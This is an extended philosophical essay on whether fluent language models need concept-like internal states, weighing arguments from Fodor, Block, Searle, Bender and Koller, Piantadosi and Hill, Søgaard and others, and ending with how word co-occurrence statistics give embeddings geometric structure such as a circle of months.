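In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "Jerry loves Paul" can also think "Paul loves Jerry", to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They explained systematicity by saying that thoughts have reusable parts. Someone who can think that Jerry loves Paul has the concepts JERRY, LOVES and PAUL and a way to combine them, and needs nothing more to think the reverse. A system that only learned associations could easily end up with one thought and not the other.

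Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks either fail to be systematic or succeed by implementing a system of parts and rules, in which case they offer no alternative to it. They meant this as a criticism, but the second option supports the case for concepts. If fluency requires systematicity, and systematicity requires reusable parts with stable contents, then a fluent network has something very like concepts.

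This is hard to test on large models because their training text contains almost every construction. Researchers instead train models on small artificial datasets and hold back some combinations for testing. In SCAN, for example, a model learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (JUMP JUMP) and is then tested on new combinations and longer sequences.

According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers (the networks behind most current language models) are nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures but have more trouble with new structures. Transformers that had seen prepositional phrases attached only to the object of a sentence failed almost completely when they had to attach one to the subject. Later researchers attributed much of this failure to accidental features of the test, and performance improved significantly when they removed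 those features. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on a series of many small artificial tasks. It matched human accuracy on new tasks and made human-like mistakes, but critics then found that it failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned.

The classic example, swapping Jerry and Paul, should be easy for transformers because it only requires putting familiar words into a familiar structure. It may also be too easy to show that a system has concepts. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, imagines a program that draws phrases such as "red circle on the sea" by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can produce all 27 combinations, so it is perfectly systematic within its small domain, but Havlík concludes that understanding the words plays no decisive role in its success. Swapping Jerry and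 Paul might likewise require only a slot that accepts any name.

A better test of concepts is what a system infers. If Jerry is married to Paul, then Paul is married to Jerry, but if Jerry loves Paul, Paul may not love Jerry. A system that can swap the names in both sentences, but infers that the swapped sentence is true in both cases, has the grammar of "loves" without the concept. Systematicity is therefore good evidence of reusable parts, but much weaker evidence that those parts are concepts. Fluency also cannot require perfect systematicity, because people fall short of it, making mistakes that Lake and Baroni's model reproduced.

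### Block's look-up machine

Block's imaginary machine is a counterexample to all three arguments if they claim that fluency without concepts is impossible in principle. Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to some fixed length, such as an hour. When a person types a sentence, A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The person replies with C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. If the programmers have done their job, the machine has a sensible reply to everything. Block said it has the intelligence of a toaster. He was arguing against the view that a capacity to respond sensibly to any remark is enough for intelligence, and he held that intelligence also depends on how the system arrives at its responses.

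Block's machine does not pass the four tests, which require a state that recurs across wordings. It has separate entries for "Is your dog well?" and "How's the dog?", and nothing connects them. It might still have some sort of content on Havlík's view. He holds that mechanical symbol manipulation already requires identifying each symbol and its position among the others, and he calls this "minimal semantic contents". *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right, the machine could still be fluent, because fluency requires less than intelligence does.

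A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. With ten acceptable words at each point, there are 10⁸⁰ possible exchanges of eighty words, about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, and two people can say eighty words in under a minute. Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, even if the laws of nature rule it out. A logically possible machine is enough to show that concepts are not logically necessary for conversation, but a machine that somebody could build might still need them.

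Block's machine manages without concepts because it has unlimited storage. A machine with limited storage would have to use the same entry for many different conversations, and an efficient way to do that would be to handle "Is your dog well?" and "How's the dog?" together. This would bring it closer to having a state that recurs across wordings. Limited storage need not produce DOG, though, because a machine could also save space by grouping sentences that merely share words.

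Concepts also play a part in the machine's history, because a team of clever people must decide which replies are sensible, just as people with concepts wrote a language model's training text.

### "It only predicts tokens"

Next-token prediction is a language model's training objective, and it leaves open how the model meets that objective. Some sceptics would reject all of this because a model "only predicts tokens", but they commit the redescription fallacy.

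In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner describe a more general form of the fallacy, which is to deny that a system has a capacity simply because we can also describe its operations in less impressive terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony, and a brain is a collection of cells that fire. The inference works only with evidence that such a system could not have the capacity. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), agrees with the sceptics that, as an engineering fact, a model predicts the next token. He finds it remarkable that this is enough to solve some reasoning problems the model has never encountered, which would be impossible if it only cut and pasted fragments of its training text.

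Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who says a model only predicts tokens wouldn't go further and say it only crunches numbers. They answer that we call it a token predictor because its developers optimised it to predict tokens. But developers then optimise chatbots to answer questions and give advice, and by the same reasoning this gives them a new function. They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it for children. WD-40 remains a product for displacing water, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it. The argument is convincing about chatbots, but it doesn't apply to base models, which also write fluently even though nobody has trained them to answer questions.

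Their other argument does apply to base models. If one system is trained on baseball and another on baking, both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to mention what each system has learned. Grzankowski and colleagues describe this as a network of associations among tokens that captures syntax and "(possibly)" meaning, a description that a sceptic about concepts could fully accept.

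Training a model to predict tokens leaves open whether it uses concepts to do so. This is also a problem for those who believe that models have concepts, because success at predicting tokens doesn't by itself show that they do.

### An inference to the best explanation

The version of the case that survives these replies is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease. Models of limited size write long, connected texts about situations that never came up in their training. A complete table of texts cannot explain this, because it would not fit in the model. Strings of stored fragments might explain a good sentence, but not a consistent story. Internal states that stand for particular characters and for categories such as DOG would explain it well, if the model reused them whenever they were relevant. If nothing simpler would, we have good reason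 to think that fluent models have such states and that any fluent system we could build would need something similar.

The argument is weakest in claiming that nothing simpler than concepts would do. Millière and Buckner mention one alternative, a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together predict reliably. A big enough collection might produce a consistent story without containing anything that corresponds to DOG, and it would be hard to tell this from the story alone.

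In 2024 Millière and Buckner suggested treating Block's look-up machine as a null hypothesis, the default explanation until evidence rules it out. Psychologists who study animals similarly rule out reflexes before they credit an animal with thought. There are too many possible sentences to store in advance, which rules out a literal look-up table but not a bag of heuristics, a collection of unconnected rules. Ruling out heuristics would take evidence about how far simpler programs get and what trained models contain. For example, suppose a model kept one state for the gardener throughout a novel, whatever words the author used for him, and changing that state changed whom the detective accused. Unconnected rules would then be a much worse explanation.

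## The case that statistics of text are enough

Some people who say that the statistics of text are enough for fluent language mean that patterns among words produce fluent text without producing anything conceptual. Others think the patterns produce fluent text because relations among words already carry conceptual content. For them, a good enough record of how "dog" relates to "bark", "lead", "vet" and "spaniel" is a large part of the concept DOG.

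These positions conflict on whether fluent models have concept-like states, so we can't choose between them by showing that a model learned everything from word statistics. Natural language processing researchers were also split in a 2022 survey, where about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense (reported in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

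### Searle's room

The best-known argument for the first position comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules and sends back fluent answers without understanding a word of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols according to their form (syntax) is not enough for meaning (semantics), so running a program is not enough for understanding.

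The argument that a system has no semantics because it only manipulates forms assumes that syntax alone can never produce semantics. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) treats that premise as an empirical claim, which may be true or false. Searle's Chinese room makes the premise seem obvious because we look for understanding in the person in the room, who plainly has none.

But the person is a small part of the system. The rule book makes the answers fit the questions, and Searle doesn't explain how it works. If it is a table of stored conversations, it is Block's look-up machine, which nobody could build. A book of feasible size would have to use the same rules for many different questions, and rules that worked for every question about dogs, however worded, would look a good deal like an internal counterpart of DOG. Some critics said that the whole room understands Chinese,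 and Searle replied that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Even so, the memorised rules might contain a counterpart of DOG that the person doesn't recognise. The argument is about understanding, so it doesn't settle what a fluent system has to contain.

### The octopus and the parrot

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied similar reasoning to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things on the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways in place of the other.

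Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus could manage small talk but would fail when a castaway asked about concrete things it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about an approaching bear. They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on the forms of language could not learn this relation, however large it became.

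Bender and Koller thought that statistics were enough for small talk, but that fluency in new situations required something more. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) quotes them as expecting the language use of a system like the octopus in their thought experiment to "eventually diverge" from that of a speaker with coherent intentions. People often cite the octopus for nearly the opposite claim, that statistics can produce fluency without meaning.

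The predictions of failure have not held up. By 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out. The octopus might still fail where a model succeeds, because models are trained on far more text than the messages of two castaways, probably including a good deal about bears. But it would then be failing for lack of text. The successes of the newest chatbots are weaker evidence that text is enough, because many of these systems have also learned from images or can run programs and receive the results. Van Duijn and colleagues note that such feedback weakens the octopus argument's premise that the system has access only to signals.

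If full fluency required meaning, as Bender and Koller's prediction implied, then the models' success would suggest that they have acquired some. Someone who still denies that they have must say that fluency never required meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this choice explicit in their retelling of the octopus story. In their version, the castaways might never notice the substitution, and the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. (Coelho Mollo and Millière go on to argue against this intuition.) This version gives up the prediction about fluency, because it stipulates that the octopus is fluent. It also no longer gives us a reason to think that the octopus lacks concept-like states, since an animal that can answer every question about coconuts may well have a state that it uses for all of them.

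In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stick linguistic forms together according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. As an argument, the phrase adds little to the octopus thought experiment. "Stochastic" describes the random draw that may pick each token, but not how the model arrived at the probabilities. "Parrot" suggests repetition, which is a poor description of systems that compose new sentences.

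Titus (2024) makes a more careful argument that statistical sensitivity explains models' behaviour better than a grasp of meaning does. Like the case for concepts, this is an inference to the best explanation, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It works only if the two explanations compete. Suppose a model uses one internal state for "dog", "hound" and "the puppy next door" because these expressions occur in similar contexts. The statistics would then explain how the model acquired the state, which in turn would explain what it writes. To rule out concepts, one would have to show that the statistics explain the output without any such state in between.

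### Text without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept that models write fluent and informative text but argue that none of it means anything. Their two premises are that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models don't have intentions of that kind.

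Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, because the other meaning would have made her sentence true. They extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall" (a boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being), and finally to all words, on the grounds that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves. A speaker has to adopt one set of conventions among many. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, but in Canada it means footwear.

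Small children talk without thinking about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she means the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". On this account, an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. That is very close to the definition of an internal analogue of a concept, so the second premise largely amounts to denying that models have such analogues.

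The evidence for that denial is weaker than the case for the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model encodes the letters b-a-t as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so the vector cannot determine which kind of bat the word refers to. But this is true only of the initial embedding, and the vectors for the two kinds of bat may differ once attention has revised them. They also argue that the same type of network can train on brain scans or protein sequences, so it cannot detect that its vectors encode words. But neurons receive electrical and chemical signals whether those began in an eye or an ear, and we don't conclude that people cannot represent sounds. Their final argument, that a system trained to predict tokens could only have implicit beliefs about tokens, repeats the redescription fallacy.

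Their argument about an imaginary language, English*, is much better. English* has the same grammar as English, but its words have very different meanings. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model trained on English* would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, and so would write the same things. Nothing inside the model would then reflect which language its text came from. This is a strong reason to think that text alone does not determine what words refer to. But it doesn't show that the model has no concept-like states, because any such states would be the same in both cases and play the same role.

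If a model's text is meaningless, we need to explain why it seems meaningful and why people learn things from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one, while knowing that the ant had said nothing. Similarly, if a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model's answer includes the word "bat", the user assumes that it means the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. On this view, there is no fact about what the model meant.

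The reader's pretence explains a single sentence well. But if the user keeps asking questions, the model will go on to write about wings and echoes rather than innings, which the pretence cannot explain. Something in the model has selected one sense of "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that models have separate states for the two kinds of bat and still deny that the models' words have meaning, since they also require a connection to conventions and to the world.

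### Extending the claim to people

Most people who hold the first position contrast models with human speakers. In his May 2026 essay *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz argues that the same account applies to both. He asks readers to imagine that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and somebody writes an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. Nobody would know what the symbols meant, but we would have learned that they predict one another. Barenholtz thinks language models have shown that the words of our own language predict one another too.

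A language model has no information about what red looks like, only the position of "red" relative to "orange", "blood", "firetruck" and every other word. "There is no content at the address," Barenholtz writes, and yet the model can learn to talk. He infers that language could always generate its own continuations, a capacity he calls autogenerative. He proposes that the brain may also produce words by exploiting the predictive structure of earlier words, though he doesn't claim that it is literally a language model. On this view, meaning is what language brings about, including more language, mental imagery and coordinated action. A remark such as "there is a chair in the living room" has no fixed content to decode, and its effects depend on whether the listener needs a seat or is about to walk through the room in the dark.

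Barenholtz developed the idea in a series of posts, starting in June 2025 with one on autogeneration as a hidden property of language. By February 2026 he was applying it to thought more generally, in a post whose subtitle calls the "internal map" an illusion. He correctly notes that people begin sentences without knowing how they will end, but a speaker who hasn't yet chosen her words may already know what she wants to say.

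The success of language models shows that a system can produce fluent text from relations among words, but not that people do it that way. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about tests of whether someone can track another person's false beliefs, on which models and children can get similar scores. The models need several orders of magnitude more language than children before this ability begins to emerge, which is a good reason to suspect that they acquire it differently. A more direct test of Barenholtz's claim would be to study people whose language is impaired but whose concepts are intact, or the reverse, for example after brain damage.

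Another objection, from a reader named Phillip Hart in a comment under Barenholtz's essay, is that children don't start with the predictive structure of a language. They hear their carers use "mummy" for a particular person, and later they notice how "mummy" combines with words like "go". If this is right, the statistical structure of text is a by-product of people using words for things. Barenholtz could reply that a structure with this origin may still be enough for an adult to use language. But the predictability of text does not support the claim in his title that language does not describe reality, because text can be both predictable and descriptive, as a railway timetable is.

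Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, are more sympathetic. They want to combine Barenholtz's idea with the work of the linguist Roy Harris, who held that language exists only in the particular acts by which people coordinate what they do. They think Barenholtz has described an archive of traces left by past speech and writing, rather than language itself. His own example supports them, since the archaeologists could predict the tablets perfectly and still not know what the symbols had meant to the people who wrote them. Bishop and Cowley add that human speakers use judgement and can be right about the world, and that other people can hold them accountable for this. However, if language exists only in the acts of people with bodies, a model's output is by definition not language, however well it reads. The distinction between language and its archive is useful, but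 it doesn't establish what a system needs in order to write fluently.

Barenholtz also assumes that the relations among words are not themselves a kind of content. Without that assumption, his description of how "red" relates to other words could describe part of a model's knowledge about red.

### Relations as content

The second position rejects the assumption. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its content from its conceptual role. They illustrate it with the equation

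*F* = *ma*,

in which force equals mass times acceleration. Few people can say what force or mass ultimately is. They can still understand the equation, because they know how the three quantities constrain one another: if the mass stays the same, twice the force gives twice the acceleration. The theory resembles Saussure's account of value, but it gives a central place to inference, whereas Saussure emphasised difference.

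Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus argument assumes that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to, and they give several counterexamples. "Justice" and "wit" don't refer to objects we can point to. Nobody has ever seen an aphid-sized accordion, and a perpetual motion machine couldn't exist, but we understand both phrases. San Francisco has no king, but we can work out where he would probably live. A treaty remains valid after somebody destroys the paper. The "morning star" and the "evening star" are both the planet Venus, but people who didn't know this had two different concepts of it, so a concept must involve more than its referent.

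Their most detailed example is a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, or chemical stamps that intelligent ants use. Nobody learned the concept by considering all of these, and a stamp needs hardly any of the physical features that typical stamps have. In each case, roughly, somebody pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has learned important parts of the concept POSTAGE STAMP.

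These examples show that individual concepts can do without a referent, but not that every concept could do so at once. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" because we know what aphids and accordions are, and both exist. "Justice" is a better example, but most people have been treated unfairly at some point and did not learn the concept only from other words. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, more relevant to some concepts than to others.

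Piantadosi and Hill also have to explain how a model could get conceptual roles from text. Like Sutskever, they argue that a model can work backwards from text to the human conceptual roles that produced it, much as one can develop a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. They mention a mathematical result from 1980 showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of one changing quantity. They also describe AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It had never encountered a zinc ion in training, but it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. These examples show that a learner can recover things that are absent from its data, but not that language models do so with concepts, which Piantadosi and Hill regard as an empirical question. They hold that we cannot determine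 what a model's words mean from its architecture, training data or training objective, because meaning depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another.

The conceptual-role view gives Piantadosi and Hill a reply to the octopus argument. Someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O cannot identify it by its chemical composition but still has the concept WATER. Likewise, an octopus that cannot identify a coconut by sight lacks part of the concept COCONUT but may have the rest. Piantadosi and Hill also have a reply to the argument from intentions. If states with the right conceptual roles cause a model to write what it writes, then its words express those states, and they count this as one kind of intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use nearly the same standard for implicit intentions but reach the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement between the two pairs is therefore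 about what is inside the models.

### Problems for conceptual role semantics

The postage stamp also illustrates a well-known problem with the theory, its holism. If the content of STAMP depends on PAYMENT and LETTER, which depend on further concepts, then a change to any one concept may change all the others. Critics such as Jerry Fodor objected that two people would then almost never share a concept, because they never have all the same beliefs. A vet and a toddler would have different concepts of a dog, and the toddler would have a new concept after learning that chocolate is bad for dogs.

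The usual reply is that roles can be similar without being identical. Piantadosi and Hill say that people's concept of water became richer when chemists discovered its composition, but wasn't meaningless before. A model could then qualify as having a concept with only part of that concept's role. But this leaves no clear way to distinguish an incomplete concept of a dog from a different concept that overlaps with it. The problem matters less for internal analogues of concepts, because a state only has to recur across contexts within one model and doesn't have to match anybody else's.

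The lack of links to perception and action is a more serious problem for a text-only model. Ned Block, who invented the look-up machine, was also a leading defender of conceptual role semantics. In his 1986 version of the theory, a concept's role includes how it connects what a person perceives to what they do. For example, someone who is afraid of dogs uses the concept DOG when they recognise one in the distance and cross the road. A model trained only on text has no such links unless we count reading as perception and writing as action, in which case any program that handles text would meet the requirement.

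How much of a concept a text-only model lacks depends on the concept. PRIME NUMBER has few links to perception, RED has many, and DOG is somewhere in between. Piantadosi and Hill accept that acting in an environment like ours may lead to the richest and most human-like understanding. Block's requirement is therefore a good reason to deny that a text-only model has our whole concept RED, but it gives little reason to think the model has no concept-like state at all.

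The theory also requires more than correlation. Piantadosi and Hill write that a model has acquired important pieces of a conceptual role once it finds it probable that people attach stamps to letters so that someone can deliver them. But a model assigns probabilities to words, and words can be probable for reasons that have nothing to do with inference. After "the moon is made of green", the most probable word is "cheese", although hardly anyone infers that the moon is made of cheese. Søgaard gives an example in which two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates slamming with doors and the other because of a chance association between doors and Benny. Only the first has learned part of the concept of slamming.

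Inference also has a direction. If Rex is a spaniel, he is a dog, but if he is a dog, he may not be a spaniel. A count of how often "spaniel" and "dog" occur near each other is the same in both directions, so a model that learned only such counts would lack an essential part of both roles. Language models learn much more than this. They predict each word from all the text before it, and their training text contains many arguments in which people draw the inference one way and refuse to draw it the other way. A model could plausibly learn the direction from these arguments. A correct answer about Rex would not prove that it had, though, because the model might be relying on the wording.

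Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and argue that even correct inference is not enough. According to many conceptual role theorists, a speaker means conjunction by "and" if they follow two rules:

- from *A* and *B* separately, infer "*A* and *B*";
- from "*A* and *B*", infer *A*, and likewise infer *B*.

Suppose a model follows both rules perfectly. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, and nobody thinks the gate has a concept of conjunction. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following the rules amounts to having the concept only if *A* and *B* are already propositions, things that can be true or false. They argue that a model's sentences don't express propositions, so its "and" doesn't express conjunction.

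A simple structure can have many interpretations, but the structure around DOG involves thousands of relations to other concepts, and very few systems would have it by accident. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised the more general worry that you can match almost any structure to any large enough collection of things if you can choose the relations freely. Søgaard answers that nobody chooses the relations freely in a language model, because a fixed measure determines how similar two vectors are. A match between a model's structure and another structure is therefore informative. It still doesn't rule out English*, whose words have all the same relations to one another but different referents.

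### Reference

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could have any meaning apart from what people give them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for the vectors in language models, and they call it the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: connecting representations to things in the world, to the senses, to other words, to the understanding that speakers share in a conversation, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the first solves Harnad's problem, because each of the others connects representations to more representations, whose own meaning would need explaining.

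According to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), models might inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. Suppose Lucy's only belief about Peano, which she got from an unreliable website, is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she is still saying something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model also got its words from such people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy (2024) also reply that inheritance cannot be a general explanation of reference. As Søgaard summarises their position, they seem to accept inheritance for certain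 kinds of words, and they conclude that models have relations among expressions but not reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models can solve the problem in another way. They draw on theories in which an internal state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, as the frog's fly-detecting neurons do. They argue that certain language models can meet this condition, particularly those that developers have trained further on human judgements of their answers. They think that cameras or a body would be neither necessary nor sufficient. They imagine a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings of everything millions of people see, hear and do. The network would have rich connections between words and sights. But like a language model, it would learn from data that other people had collected, so the question of how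 its states came to be about the world would remain.

A model could have concept-like states even if none of its words referred to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with phlogiston, which does not exist, but they still had a concept of it. They used it to make predictions, combined it with other concepts and could misapply it by their own standards. The four tests check for something similar in a model. A model trained on English* would get the same results as one trained on English, although the two models' words would refer to different things if they referred to anything. The theory of reference bears on whether a state that passes the tests tracks dogs or only text about dogs, but either way the state could explain how the model writes fluently about dogs.

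### Søgaard's map of the positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by the kinds of semantics people attribute to models. He uses "inferential semantics" to mean the relations among pieces of text, and "referential semantics" to mean the relations between text and the world, or some representation of the world. He finds that researchers have defended five combinations.

| What models have, according to this position | Some of its defenders |
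|---|---|
| Syntax and no semantics | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inferential semantics only | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Inferential semantics, and reference because the model's internal structure resembles the structure of what the words are about | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Inferential semantics, and reference through a chain of use that leads back to the language community | Mandelkern and Linzen |
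| Inferential semantics, with reference only in chatbots that have learned from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard defends a sixth combination, in which base models and chatbots both have inferential and referential semantics. On his view, reference depends on internal structure as well as external history. Colour words might get their reference mainly through structure, because each colour has a place among the others, while names like "Peano" would get theirs mainly through history.

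Søgaard argues against the idea that only chatbots can refer by imagining a base model so good at conversation that further training changes none of its weights. The chatbot would then be identical to the base model, but if only chatbots could refer, only the chatbot's words would do so. Søgaard finds this absurd, though not everyone would. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one but isn't money, because of where it came from. He has a better argument against relying on history alone. A model might learn nothing from its training text except that capital letters often follow full stops. It would have the same connection to the language community as any other model, but it would be strange to say that it understood the words.

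Søgaard is less convincing when he suggests that those who say "all syntax" really accept inferential semantics. He reasons that models cannot memorise all their training data and that guessing well requires semantics, but heuristics might also be enough to guess well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models mean anything even by "and", so at least some people reject inferential semantics too.

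Søgaard's standard for inferential semantics is also quite easy to meet. A model only has to acquire a "world model", which he defines as a network of relations among concepts, or proxies for concepts, that covers a good part of everyday life and that people can partly interpret. By this definition, WordNet, a database of how English words relate in meaning, can be a world model, even though it does nothing until somebody consults it. The tests for a concept-like state are stricter because they require the system to use the state. Søgaard admits that it is hard to tell whether a language model meets even his own standard. A model that has learned to tell verbs from nouns may look very much like one that has learned to tell processes from things.

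## How word statistics produce concept-like structure

If a model gets conceptual roles from text, relations between concepts must somehow be present in patterns among words. Researchers can now explain much of this mathematically for the simplest patterns, which are counts of which words occur near each other.

### From counts to vectors

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) traces the distributional hypothesis to the linguists Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth (1957). Harris held that the contexts in which a linguistic unit occurs characterise it. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Dog" and "hound" both occur near "lead", "bark" and "vet", so a program could group them without any information about animals. But "hot" and "cold" also occur in much the same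 contexts, so "similar meanings" has to include opposites.

A raw count is a poor measure of how closely two words are associated, because "the" occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(*i*, *j*) = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of *i* and *j*, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word on its own. Suppose that "dog" is one word in 1,000 and "bark" one in 10,000. By chance, the two would make up one in 10 million nearby pairs. If they actually make up 20 in 10 million, their PMI is log 20, or about 3. Words that occur together as often as expected by chance have a PMI of 0, and words that occur together less often than that have a negative PMI.

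The embedding program word2vec produces vectors close to those one would get from a table of these values, without ever calculating the table. It works through a text, making the vectors of words that occur together more alike and those of unrelated words less alike. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting vectors approximate the leading eigenvectors of a matrix (a square table of numbers) whose entries are very close to PMI for weak associations but can never exceed 2.

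### Four seasons

A small example shows what an eigenvector is and how a table of associations can turn into a shape. Suppose the names of the seasons have these invented associations:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **spring** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **summer** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **autumn** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Assigning a number to each season gives a pattern of four numbers. Each number can then be replaced with a weighted sum of all four, using the entries in that season's row as the weights. If this multiplies the whole pattern by a constant, the pattern is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues account for more of the table.

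If every season starts with 1, every season ends up with 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. This pattern has the largest eigenvalue, but it gives every season the same value.

If winter is given 1, summer −1 and the other two 0, winter's new number is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and summer's is −0.9. Spring and autumn stay at 0 because the contributions from winter and summer cancel. The eigenvalue is therefore 0.9. The contrast between spring and autumn has the same eigenvalue, by the same calculation. The last pattern alternates between 1 and −1 around the year, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

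To get coordinates from a pattern, scale it so that its squares add up to 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the contrast between winter and summer, this gives winter √0.9 / √2, or about 0.67. With the two contrasts as axes, the seasons are at

- winter (0.67, 0)
- spring (0, 0.67)
- summer (−0.67, 0)
- autumn (0, −0.67).

They lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used nothing but the table.

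The order comes from the unequal associations. If every pair of different seasons had an association of 0.3, the eigenvalues would be 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The seasons would then sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each equally far from the other three, so they would have no order.

The circle also leaves a lot open. Rotating it or flipping it over would fit the table just as well, and the table would be the same if the year ran backwards. The associations determine which seasons are neighbours, but not which one comes next or which one is cold. This is a small version of the problem that the imaginary language English* raises, where words keep all their relations to one another but refer to different things. (A language model reads words in order, so it could learn the direction of the year from phrases like "winter turned to spring".)

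### Months, years and states

In the season table, the association between two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and assume it holds for words on a continuous scale, so that January and March, for example, are as closely associated as June and August.

Given this symmetry, words equally spaced on a cycle provably get coordinates that follow waves. For months, one pair of coordinates completes one cycle per year, the next pair completes two, and so on. In real text, the association between months falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. The two leading coordinates therefore form a circle, and the faster waves bend it in further dimensions. Years of history don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve for them.

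To test this, Karkada and colleagues counted how often pairs of the 25,000 most frequent words occurred within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They calculated embeddings directly from the resulting table. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually got their overall size wrong. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that they partly break the symmetry.

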